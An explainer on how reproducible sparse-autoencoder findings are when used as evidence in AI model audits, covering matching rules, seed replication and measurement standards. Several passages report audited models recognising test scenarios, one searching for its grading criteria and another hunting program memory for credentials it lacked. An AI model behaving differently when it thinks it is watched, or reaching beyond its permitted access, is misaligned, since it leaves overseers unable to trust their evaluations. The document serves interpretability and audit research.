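# Stability requirements for sparse-autoencoder findings in AI audits

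## What a sparse-autoencoder finding is and how it enters an audit

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to express the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few learned directions, chosen from many thousands. Researchers who study the internals of language models use SAEs because some of these directions respond to things a person can name, such as DNA sequences, legal terms or text that looks faked. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has cited such directions in the safety assessments it publishes with new models. Here, a finding is a claim about the audited model that rests on one or more of these directions and is offered as audit evidence.

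### Activations, superposition and the dictionary

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer and every token it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector, from which later layers compute. Single entries of that list seldom have a tidy meaning, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the network represents more properties than it has dimensions, by giving each property a direction and using only a few directions at a time. As Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries is

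$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j ,$$

where the $f_j$ are the directions of the model features (the properties that the model itself is supposed to represent), $m$ is much larger than $n$, and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. Nobody has the list of $f_j$ for a real language model. An SAE is an attempt to estimate it, in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

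The encoder turns the vector $x$ into a long list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up the matching columns of $W_{dec}$ to rebuild $x$. Each entry of $z$, together with its column, is called a latent. The columns form the dictionary, and the number of columns is the dictionary's width. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model whose activation vectors have 2,304 entries, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries 32 times as wide, with 73,728 latents each.

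The classic training loss charges for bad reconstruction and for activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

The variants differ mainly in how they keep $z$ sparse. The oldest uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and relies on the $L_1$ penalty (the second term) to push weak activations to zero. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, sets activations below it to zero, and leaves those above it unchanged. The L0 is the average number of latents active per token.

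A toy case shows what these rules do. Take activations with three entries and a dictionary of four latents, with directions $d_1=(1,0,0)$, $d_2=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$, $d_3=(0,\,0.8,\,-0.6)$ and $d_4=(-0.6,\,-0.8,\,0)$. Let the encoder simply project onto each direction, with no biases. For $x=(2,\,1.6,\,1.3)$ the projections are 2, 2, 0.5 and −2.48. TopK with $k=2$ keeps the first two latents, so that

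$$x = 2d_1 + 2d_2 + e, \qquad \hat{x}=(2,\,1.2,\,1.6), \qquad e=(0,\,0.4,\,-0.3).$$

The error $e$ has a squared length of 0.25, about 3% of the squared length of $x$. A JumpReLU dictionary with a threshold of 0.6 on the third latent gives the same result. A plain ReLU would activate the third latent at 0.5 and reconstruct $x$ exactly. With an $L_1$ penalty of $\lambda=1$, the lowest-loss code sets the third latent to zero but also shrinks the two strong ones from 2 to 1.5.

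The error here is $0.5\,d_3$. If $d_3$ were the direction that marks a contrived test, an auditor who read only the two active latents would miss it.

### From latent to finding

Training a sparse autoencoder produces many unlabelled vectors. Turning these into a statement about a model takes several more steps, and the auditor makes a choice at each one. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report of test results released with that model, is detailed enough to show these steps.

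| Step | What the auditor chooses | What Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the activations | Layer; snapshot (a copy of the model saved during training) | The middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant |
| Train the dictionary | Width, L0, activation rule, training text, random seed | One SAE, with a check that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots |
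| Select latents | Ranking rule and comparison texts | Ranked latents by how much their average activation rose from an early snapshot to the final model, then picked four |
| Label them | Which texts to read, and who reads them | Read the texts that activate each latent and the output words it promotes; a language model labelled most latents, people labelled the four |
| Test them | Ablation or steering, strength, controls | Steered against each direction at every token; compared with ten random latents |

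Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero. Steering adds a positive or negative multiple of the latent's direction to the model's activations while the model runs. The random seed in the second row fixes the SAE's starting weights. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that changing only the seed can produce substantially different latents.

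Choosing which latents to study also leaves a lot of room for judgment. One of the four chosen latents has the index 1016802, which suggests a dictionary of at least a million latents. The ranked lists that included the four also contained latents for colons in data files, word fragments and sexual roleplay, and the sexual roleplay latent ranked first on a set of financial-crime scenarios. Anthropic followed up the latents that were relevant to its question, which is a reasonable way to explore but means the selection wasn't based on ranking alone.

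The audit examined evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given 100 synthetic honeypots, prompts that offer a model the chance to misbehave while apparently unobserved. It wrote that the situation looked like a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none. If the model's good behaviour depends on recognising the test, it is a poor guide to behaviour after release. The latent whose activation on these honeypots rose most over post-training was one that people had labelled "fake or suspicious content". Anthropic measured the activation on the prompts alone, so the rise cannot be a response to the model's own remarks about tests.

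Anthropic then inhibited fourteen directions: the four latents, six more found by ad hoc searches, and four computed without an SAE, by subtracting the activations on one prompt ("The following is a real scenario.") from those on its opposite. All fourteen made the model mention tests less often. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, to 8–9% at most, but for most directions the rate was between 1 and 5% or still zero. The ten random latents, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones, reduced the mentions less and produced no misaligned actions. This counts against the explanation that any strong enough steering makes a model misbehave. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of these prompts without steering.

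The effect generalized poorly. Steering produced only one or a few extra misaligned answers on 50 research-sabotage prompts and had no effect on the financial-crime scenarios. In 1,000 unsteered answers from an earlier snapshot, the activations of the four latents separated aligned from misaligned conduct only weakly, though better than chance. Anthropic also tuned the steering strength by hand. It could not rule out that its directions mix evaluation awareness with something closer to ethics, in which case subtracting them would remove both.

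It concluded that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoids misconduct partly because it recognises tests and partly because of other improvements, and that developers need more realistic tests. It still judged the model very likely to be among the most trustworthy systems released so far, and recommended that audits of model internals become a standard part of pre-release evaluation.

The steering result is more robust than the labels. Pushing the model along these directions changed its behavior on these prompts, which remains true whatever another dictionary might contain, and directions obtained without an SAE had similar effects. The labels rest on people reading the texts that activate a handful of latents in a single dictionary, and Anthropic does not describe a second SAE with a different seed, width or layer.

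### Four kinds of claim

The sentence "the model's internals show evaluation awareness" can mean several things, and the evidence it needs depends on which.

A presence claim is a claim that the model represents X. Anthropic made one when it wrote that Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally represents concepts relevant to evaluation awareness. Such a claim is true only if the latent tracks something in the model and the label names it correctly.

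An activity claim is a claim that X was active on these inputs. Anthropic made many such claims when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It picked out latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, sampled transcripts from training, and flagged any transcript on which a latent's peak activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A Claude-based pipeline then sorted the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the latent had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model merely reading about the concept. This step was needed because a latent can have the right label and still fire where the behaviour of interest is absent. In one of the remaining cases, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work.

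A causal claim is that X drives this behaviour, and the usual test is ablation or steering. Even a clear test result can be open to more than one interpretation. In the Mythos Preview work, latents related to transgressive actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, so the label did not show even whether the effect would be positive or negative. Anthropic also used SAE latents in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to that assessment, as reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, inhibiting representations of evaluation awareness made the model cooperate modestly more with misuse. The steering results are consistent with two explanations. The tests may understate how often the model would assist misuse once deployed, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same check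 would operate in deployment.

An absence claim is a claim that the model has no X. Auditors would most like to make this kind of claim, but SAEs support it least, because when no feature for X activates, X may be missing from the model or only from the SAE's dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) lists unpredictable gaps in coverage among the weaknesses of SAEs. Anthropic avoided an absence claim when it described an episode in which Mythos Preview searched a running program's memory for credentials it did not have. It reported only that neither its SAE nor a second method gave clear evidence that the model knew the actions were explicitly wrong.

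Practice has since changed somewhat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, uses natural language autoencoders for its white-box analysis. In this method, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced, one language model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from that description. The output is easier to read than a list of latents, but it is still difficult to validate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they cannot check their readings of evaluation awareness against ground truth, because nobody can observe what the model believes.

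### Precision and trueness

Other fields that judge instruments already have terms for this problem. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), the first part of the international standard ISO 5725, splits accuracy into precision and trueness. Precision is how closely independent test results agree with each other under stipulated conditions. Trueness is how closely the expectation of the results (their long-run average) agrees with a true value, represented by an accepted reference value. A scale that reads 71.3 kg five times in a row for a 70 kg weight has excellent precision but poor trueness.

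A line of algebra shows why an auditor can test one without a reference and not the other. Write each result as

$$y_i = \mu + \delta + e_i ,$$

with $\mu$ the true value, $\delta$ the systematic error and $e_i$ the random error of the $i$-th measurement. The difference between two results is $y_i - y_j = e_i - e_j$. Both $\mu$ and $\delta$ have dropped out, so repetition alone reveals the spread of the random errors, and that spread is what precision describes. To learn $\delta$, the auditor must average the results and subtract $\mu$, which takes a value for $\mu$ from somewhere else. With SAEs, $\mu$ would be the model features themselves. If every SAE of a given design distorts them in the same way, a hundred retrainings will agree with one another and the distortion will stay in $\delta$, out of sight.

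ISO allows four sources for an accepted reference value: scientific theory, certification by a national or international organization, consensus from collaborative experiments, or, where these are not available, the mean of a specified population of measurements. For the features of a real language model, only the last is possible. One could train many dictionaries and use what they share as the reference, but then any fault they all shared would not count as error.

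The standard also distinguishes repeatability, which is precision when the laboratory, operator and equipment stay the same, from reproducibility, which is precision when all three change but the method stays the same. A developer that retrains its own SAE with a new seed is doing something close to a repeatability test. An outside auditor who trains an SAE on the same model with the same recipe is doing something close to a reproducibility test, which is more demanding.

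ISO 5725 applies to only some sparse-autoencoder findings, because it covers only methods that return a single value on a continuous scale. The rate of misaligned actions under steering and a latent's average activation on a set of prompts are such values, but the claim that a dictionary contains a latent for suspicious content is not. Two training runs produce two large sets of vectors in no common order, so someone has to decide what counts as the same latent before anyone can say whether the runs agree.

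## Deciding when two dictionaries contain the same latent

To check whether a finding recurs in a second dictionary, an auditor needs a matching rule, which scores how similar two latents are and then turns the scores into pairs or counts. Both steps involve choices. On one set of small dictionaries, the share of latents that two runs have in common ranged from about 1% to about 30% depending on those choices.

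### Matching by direction

The score that takes the least compute is the decoder cosine. If every latent's direction has unit length, the decoder cosine of latent $j$ in dictionary A and latent $k$ in dictionary B is $c = d_j \cdot d_k$. It requires only the two sets of weights, with no text, but both SAEs must be trained on the same layer of the same model.

There are two usual ways to get from cosines to matches. One-to-one matching gives every latent exactly one partner and picks the pairing with the largest total cosine, which an algorithm called the Hungarian method finds. Best-match counting pairs each latent in A with its closest latent in B, even if that one already has a partner, and counts the latent as shared if the cosine reaches a threshold. Suppose that two dictionaries have two latents each, with these cosines:

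| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| $a_2$ | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Best-match counting pairs both $a_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$, and at a threshold of 0.7 both count as shared. The Hungarian method chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ and $a_2$ with $b_2$ gives 1.10, while the crossed pairing gives 1.15, so $a_1$ is matched at 0.30 and looks unstable even though it has the closest counterpart of any latent. Best-match counting has a different flaw, because its result depends on which dictionary the comparison starts from. Starting from B, the best match for $b_2$ is only 0.30, so only half of the dictionary counts as shared. Best-match counting is the natural choice for an auditor who cares about one particular latent. One-to-one matching gives a fairer count for a whole dictionary, because it can't match the same latent to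 several others.

The threshold is conventionally a cosine similarity of 0.7. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) includes the share of latents above this threshold among the existing measures it compares, and *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) uses it to separate strong matches from weak ones. A match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, since two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space of Gemma-2-2B typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.02, in absolute value. But the threshold is a loose test of sameness, because a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. If a latent from one run has a cosine of 0.7 with a latent from a second run, and that latent has a cosine of 0.7 with one from a third, the first and third can still be at right angles (the lowest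 possible cosine is $2 \times 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02$). Anyone who claims that a latent recurs in three runs therefore has to compare all three pairs or name one run as the reference.

Decoder cosines are harder to interpret when the two dictionaries come from different layers, because each was trained to reconstruct different activations. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) instead describes each latent by the contexts on which it fires most strongly, and measures the distance between two latents' sets of contexts in a shared space. Two latents can match without firing on the same tokens, as long as their contexts are similar. An audit would need a method like this only if the replication used a different layer.

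### Matching by activation

Co-activation ignores direction and compares when two latents fire. With $h_j(t)$ for the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$, and sums taken over many tokens,

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t h_j(t)\,h_k(t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t h_j(t)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t h_k(t)^2}} .$$

The score is 1 if both latents fire on the same tokens with proportional strength and 0 if they never fire together. For example, on four tokens, activations of (2, 0, 1, 0) and (4, 0, 2, 0) give 1, while (2, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0) give 0.14.

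Suvorikova and colleagues use two small constructions to prove that a pair of latents can score high on one measure and low on the other, even when reconstruction is exact. In the first, every activation vector is $x = z\,g$, with a fixed direction $g$ and a strength $z$ that varies between tokens. One latent fires with strength $z$ whenever $z$ is at most 2, another whenever $z$ is above 2, and both have the direction $g$. Their contributions always sum to $x$, with a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0. In the second, $x = z(g_1 + g_2)$, with $g_1$ and $g_2$ at right angles. Both latents fire with strength $z$ on every token, one along $g_1$ and the other along $g_2$. Reconstruction is exact, the decoder cosine is 0 and the co-activation is 1.

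Suppose two training runs both learn the first pair of latents. A rule that compares only directions cannot distinguish the latent for weak signals from the latent for strong ones. It may match each run's weak-signal latent with the other run's strong-signal latent and give a perfect agreement score, even though the matched latents never fire on the same token.

Trained dictionaries disagree in the same way, if less completely. Suvorikova and colleagues trained five TopK SAEs with different seeds on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model, and gave each 64 latents. Averaged over the ten pairs of runs, the same dictionaries produced these scores:

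| Way of matching | Decoder cosine | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, average score | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Best match, average score | 0.44 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Best match, share of latents at 0.7 or above | 1% | 29–31% |

The ranges in the last column come from two sets of test stories, one about families and one about animals. The averages differ moderately between the two scores, but the shares differ by a factor of more than 25 because small shifts in scores near the threshold cause large changes in the shares.

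Unrelated latents can co-activate by chance, so the higher figure isn't necessarily the better one. Each of these SAEs keeps 16 of its 64 latents active per token, so an average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. Two unrelated latents that fire that often can reach a co-activation of 0.25 by chance. Subtracting each latent's average activation first, which turns the score into an ordinary correlation, lowers the one-to-one average from 0.57 to 0.48. Chance co-activation is lower in wide dictionaries with few active latents. But a latent for a rare concept may not fire anywhere in a sample of ordinary text, in which case the formula divides zero by zero, so the test texts have to contain the concept.

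### Matching by effect

A third score compares the effects of two latents on the model's output. Suvorikova and colleagues subtract one latent's contribution, $h_j d_j$, from the activation vector and record how the output changes. They repeat this for the other latent and take the cosine of the two changes over all inputs. For a language model, the output could be its logits, the scores from which it picks the next token.

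If the later layers were linear, effect similarity would equal the co-activation times the cosine of the two directions after those layers have transformed them. Latents that never fire together would then have an effect similarity of zero, whatever their directions. A high decoder cosine does not guarantee that two latents have similar effects. For example, suppose two latents point along $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors. Their decoder cosine is 0.98, but if the later layers respond only to $v$, the two latents push the output in exactly opposite directions.

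Li ran a large comparison of effects on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two vision encoders, which turn an image into a grid of vectors. There were three settings, each a combination of encoder, layer and width. In each, Li trained five SAEs from different seeds, sampled 128 latents from every SAE, and found each latent's partner in the other four dictionaries by one-to-one matching on decoder cosine. That makes 2,560 pairs per setting. The output test ablates the first latent, runs the remaining layers, and records the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output on 500 images that neither trained an SAE nor set a rule's prediction. It then does the same with the partner, which gives a change $\delta'$, and computes

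$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2} .$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differ by at most half the size of the first. A partner that changes the output in exactly the right direction, but only half as much, scores 0.25 and just passes. Li chose this bound by judgment and also reported the shares at a stricter and a looser one:

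| Setting | Latents active per token | Pass at 0.1 | Pass at 0.25 | Pass at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, width 6,144 | 552 | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| SigLIP, layer 11, width 6,144 | 223 | 34% | 41% | 46% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, width 3,072 | 76 | 61% | 70% | 75% |

Pairs rarely pass by chance. In one control, Li froze the second SAE's directions at their random starting values, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed. In another, added after the main results, Li kept the trained dictionaries but shuffled the partners among the sampled latents, and none of 4,608 pairs passed. SAEs trained on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations produced one pass among 2,560 pairs in one setting and none in the other setting Li tried.

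However, high cosines did not guarantee a pass. At DINOv2 layer 6, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both their decoder directions and their encoder rows (the weights that determine how strongly each latent responds), but 208 of them failed. Li also built altered copies of each SAE in which every latent kept its decoder direction but received another latent's encoder row. All 640 of these pairs had a decoder cosine of 1, and none passed. The one-to-one rule does not explain most of the failures either. When Li replaced the single partner with a weighted sum of all latents in the second dictionary, the number of passes in the best setting rose only from 1,790 to 1,852.

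DINOv2 and SigLIP are vision models, so these pass rates should not be assumed to hold for language models. The same procedure would work on a language model, with logits in place of image vectors. A pass would still not show that a latent's label is correct. Li tried to check whether latents that pass keep their meaning by comparing where they fire with outlines of objects in the images, but more than 90% of the sampled latents fitted no object category well enough to be named.

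### What a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves out

The output test is slow because it runs the later layers for every ablation. Li therefore also computed the same ratio at the layer where the ablation takes place and called it the layer error. On a single token the two latents contribute $h_j d_j$ and $h_k d_k$, and the squared distance between these contributions is $h_j^2 + h_k^2 - 2h_j h_k c$. Summing over tokens and dividing by the sum of $h_j^2$ gives

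$$\text{layer error} = 1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho ,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the co-activation on the test tokens, and $r$ is the overall firing strength of the second latent divided by that of the first. The formula joins the two scores that can disagree completely on their own, and adds a penalty for firing too strongly or too weakly.

For a given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, where it equals $1 - (c\rho)^2$. The figures below are calculated from this formula, not measured. If a pair just reaches the usual threshold of $c = 0.7$, and its latents fire on exactly the same tokens in perfect proportion, so that $\rho = 1$, the error is still at least $1 - 0.49 = 0.51$. The partner therefore misses at least 51% of the first latent's contribution, measured in squared length, and 60% if the two fire equally strongly. If co-activation is also 0.7, the minimum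 rises to 76%.

An error of 0.25 or less requires $(c\rho)^2 \ge 0.75$, so $c\rho$ must be at least 0.866. If direction and co-activation agree equally well, $c$ and $\rho$ must each be at least about 0.93. A decoder cosine of 0.7 is too low whatever the firing pattern, because $\rho$ cannot exceed 1.

Li's data support the same conclusion. In a DINOv2 setting reserved for development, the cosine thresholds that best predicted the output test were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. In the three main settings, that pair of thresholds mispredicted between 57 and 86 of 2,560 outcomes, while a layer error of at most 0.25 mispredicted between 23 and 34. Li thought of the layer error only after seeing the main results, which is normally a reason for caution, but it still predicted better than the cosine thresholds on new images and on a second sample of latents. At DINOv2 layer 6, computing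 the layer error added about 0.01 seconds per pair, compared with about 1.1 seconds for the output test.

The layer error can't fully replace the output test. One pair had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451 on images that weren't used to select it. An auditor could use the layer error to screen many candidates, then run the output test on the few latents the finding depends on.

### Comparing whole dictionaries

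All of these scores compare one pair of latents at a time. Suvorikova and colleagues compare entire dictionaries using optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another that minimizes the total distance moved. Each latent $j$ in A receives a weight $a_j$, its share of the dictionary's total energy, where a latent's energy is its average squared activation. Latents in B are weighted the same way. The method then moves A's weight onto B's latents. The distance from $j$ to $k$ is $2(1-\rho_{jk})$, which is 0 for latents that fire in perfect proportion and 2 for latents that never fire together. The transport plan $P$ lists how much weight moves from each $j$ to each $k$ to minimize the total distance, with an added penalty that spreads the weight out and makes the plan easier to compute.

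The total cost measures the distance between the dictionaries, and the fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ is the share of latent $j$'s weight that goes to latent $k$. This allows for partial matches, including when one latent splits into several. In TinyStories-1M, a latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" in one run sent 98.75% of its weight to a similar latent in another run, but this supplied only 54.76% of the second latent's weight, a difference that a yes-or-no threshold would hide.

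Because weights and costs come from a finite sample of documents, Suvorikova and colleagues also derive confidence intervals. They treat the trained SAEs as fixed and ask how much the result would change with another sample of documents. Each document's activations shift the estimated weights and costs a little. The method calculates the effect of that shift on the final figure, $\psi_i$ for document $i$, and uses the variance of these effects across $N$ documents:

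$$\text{estimate} \pm 1.96\,\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\psi)/N} .$$

Another option is to resample whole documents and recompute the plan each time. On TinyStories-1M, the average cost between runs was 0.026 higher on family stories than on animal stories, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.030. That interval applies only to the five SAEs used. When the calculation allowed for variation between seeds instead, the interval widened to 0.016–0.037. A narrow interval for fixed dictionaries therefore doesn't show that another training run would give a similar result.

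The intervals can also fail where auditors most need them. Suvorikova and colleagues ran a simulation in which one document in 200 belonged to a rare type with a large effect on the result. With samples of 64 documents, the nominal 95% intervals for a set of four quantities all contained the true values in only 27.5% of trials, because most samples had no rare documents. With 1,024 documents, they all did so in 92.5% of trials. Text that activates a latent for deception or for recognising a test may well be rare in this sense, so a random sample of ordinary documents would be a poor basis for such an interval.

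The total cost has two further weaknesses as audit evidence. First, the spreading penalty distorts it. At the main setting for TinyStories-1M, a dictionary compared with itself had a cost of about 0.38 instead of 0, while different runs had a cost of just over 1. Second, energy weighting gives most weight to latents that fire often or strongly. In three larger models, between 2 and 16 latents held about half of a dictionary's energy, and they often fired on punctuation and function words. The least energetic latents held about a tenth of the energy and accounted for 28–40% of the cost. Two dictionaries can therefore look close overall and still disagree about the one latent that a finding depends on.

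### Fixing the rule before the comparison

The right score depends on the type of claim. For an activity claim, the counterpart should fire on the same inputs, so the natural measure is co-activation on the kind of inputs the claim describes. For a presence claim, the counterpart should share both the direction and the firing pattern. The layer error of the best match reflects both, but someone still has to check the label separately.

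For a causal claim, the auditor should compare the latents' outputs. If the evidence is an ablation, Li's test applies directly. Steering of the kind Anthropic used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead adds a multiple of the direction at every token, whether or not the latent fires there, so co-activation doesn't affect the result. For two directions steered with equal strength, the formula reduces to $2 - 2c$, where $c$ is the decoder cosine, so meeting the 0.25 bound requires a cosine of at least 0.875. Even then, the auditor should repeat the steering with the counterpart, because nearly parallel directions can have opposite effects.

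Matching rules don't apply to absence claims, because there is no latent to match. The transport cost suits claims about a whole training recipe, such as whether one kind of SAE gives more consistent dictionaries than another.

None of this helps much if a developer can choose the rule after seeing the results. The TinyStories dictionaries share 1% of their latents or about 30%, depending on the score, and the pass rate at DINOv2 layer 6 doubles from the strictest bound to the loosest. A standard would have to fix the score, the choice between one-to-one and best-match pairing, the threshold and the test texts before anyone trains the second SAE. Li shows that this is practical, having set the bound of 0.25, the cosine thresholds and the first two controls before the main measurements and marked every later addition in the paper. A threshold fixed in advance may still be the wrong one, but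 also reporting the result at one stricter and one looser bound, as Li did, lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the threshold.

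## Replication across random seeds

After the auditor chooses a matching rule, the developer retrains the dictionary several times on the same layer of the same model, using a different random seed each time, and reports how many of the new dictionaries contain a match for the latent behind the finding. If $X$ of $N$ retrained dictionaries contain a match, then $\hat p = X/N$ estimates the latent's reappearance probability $p$, the chance that an independently retrained SAE contains a match for it.

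A low value means that another team following the same recipe would probably not have obtained that latent, so the finding depends partly on the random seed, which has nothing to do with the audited model. The latent's label may still be correct.

### What a new seed changes

SAE training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, to order the activations, and often to choose the text that produces them. Most studies of seeds change only the starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues also kept the order fixed. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) did the same in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, and they warn that a shared order probably makes dictionaries easier to match. *Massive Activations Confound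 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses three seeds for the starting weights but only one for the data order in its experiments on crosscoders, a relative of the SAE.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) used the opposite design in *Archetypal SAE*, changing the data order but starting every run from the same dictionary. They also report that minor changes to the dataset can significantly alter an ordinary SAE's dictionary, so the choice of text is a separate source of variation.

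It is still unclear how much these choices affect a reappearance rate. Lim and colleagues leave open whether their stable latents would reappear if the data were reordered. Until someone measures this, a rate obtained with a fixed data order is best read as an upper estimate of what an outside auditor would find, since the auditor would normally use different text in a different order.

Public SAE collections can hide how much a finding depends on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its open collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. An auditor can't count agreement between two SAEs from such a collection as agreement between independent runs.

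A standard should require each retraining of the sparse autoencoder to use new starting weights, a new data order and a new sample of text. If a latent then fails to reappear, the developer can vary these one at a time to find out which it depends on.

### Why the published figures range from 30% to 75%

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the output of one feedforward block in Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They matched the latents one-to-one twice, once by encoder rows and once by decoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, shared 30%.

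After seven more SAEs were trained on Pythia-160M, bringing the total to nine, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly with more runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that goes to zero.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied individual latents at a larger scale. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using a billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. They took one dictionary as the anchor and looked for each of its latents in the other 95, counting a match when the best decoder cosine was at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. The rates clustered at the two extremes, with many latents reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

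They call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of runs and stable if it reappears in at least 95%. For this layer and width, 9.8% of latents were unstable and 52.2% were stable in one of their comparisons, and 8.0% and 44.7% in another. As the training budget rose from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept growing, but at a slowing rate.

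Part of the gap between the studies comes from differences in what they count. Suppose a dictionary has 100 latents, of which 60 always reappear in another run, 30 reappear half the time and 10 never do. On average, 75 latents have a match in any one other run and 25 don't, but only about 10 lack a match in all of eight other runs. An audit report could correctly describe this dictionary as 75% reproducible, 60% stable or 10% unstable.

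| Setting | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Match in one other run, by encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M, 32,000 latents | Match in one other run, by encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M, 32,000 latents | No match in any of eight other runs | 35% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Average share of 95 other runs with a decoder match | 75% |
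| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Match in at most 5% of 95 other runs | 8–10% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70m, 8,192 latents | Match in both of two other runs | 64% |

The fair comparison is therefore between 30% or 42% and 75%, and between 35% and roughly 10%, which still leaves a large difference. The choice between one-to-one and best-match pairing explains little of it, because both teams tried the alternative and got nearly the same result. Paulo and Belrose's rule is stricter because it also requires the encoder rows to agree. The models, the widths, the number of active latents and the place in the network where the SAE takes its input also differ, and nobody has changed these one at a time to see how much each contributes.

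The measured share of stable latents can also depend on which latents are counted. When Lim and colleagues allowed 256 active latents per token, only 3.4% of all latents were stable, but 69% never fired, and about 16% of those that did fire were stable. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions are nearly unrelated. It also ignores the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a match. This would be a serious error for a finding that rests on steering, because the matched latent would push the model the other way.

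Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their dictionaries are across runs, using the average similarity under one-to-one matching. This average would help people compare training methods, but it would be less useful for an audit, because one latent in ten may almost never reappear in other runs even when the dictionary's average is 0.75. The developer has to report how many runs reproduce the specific latent that the finding uses.

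### What the unstable latents contain

If unstable latents were mere noise, an auditor could discard them without much loss. The evidence is more mixed.

Unstable latents matter less to the model on average. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%, so to compensate they removed four unstable latents for every stable one. The unstable latents still had a much smaller effect on both prediction and reconstruction.

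Unstable latents also tend to respond to simpler patterns. A language model wrote explanations of what activates each latent, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the explanations for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% of the explanations for unstable latents and 32.0% of those for stable ones. Given only the explanations, GPT-5 sorted 100 of them into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

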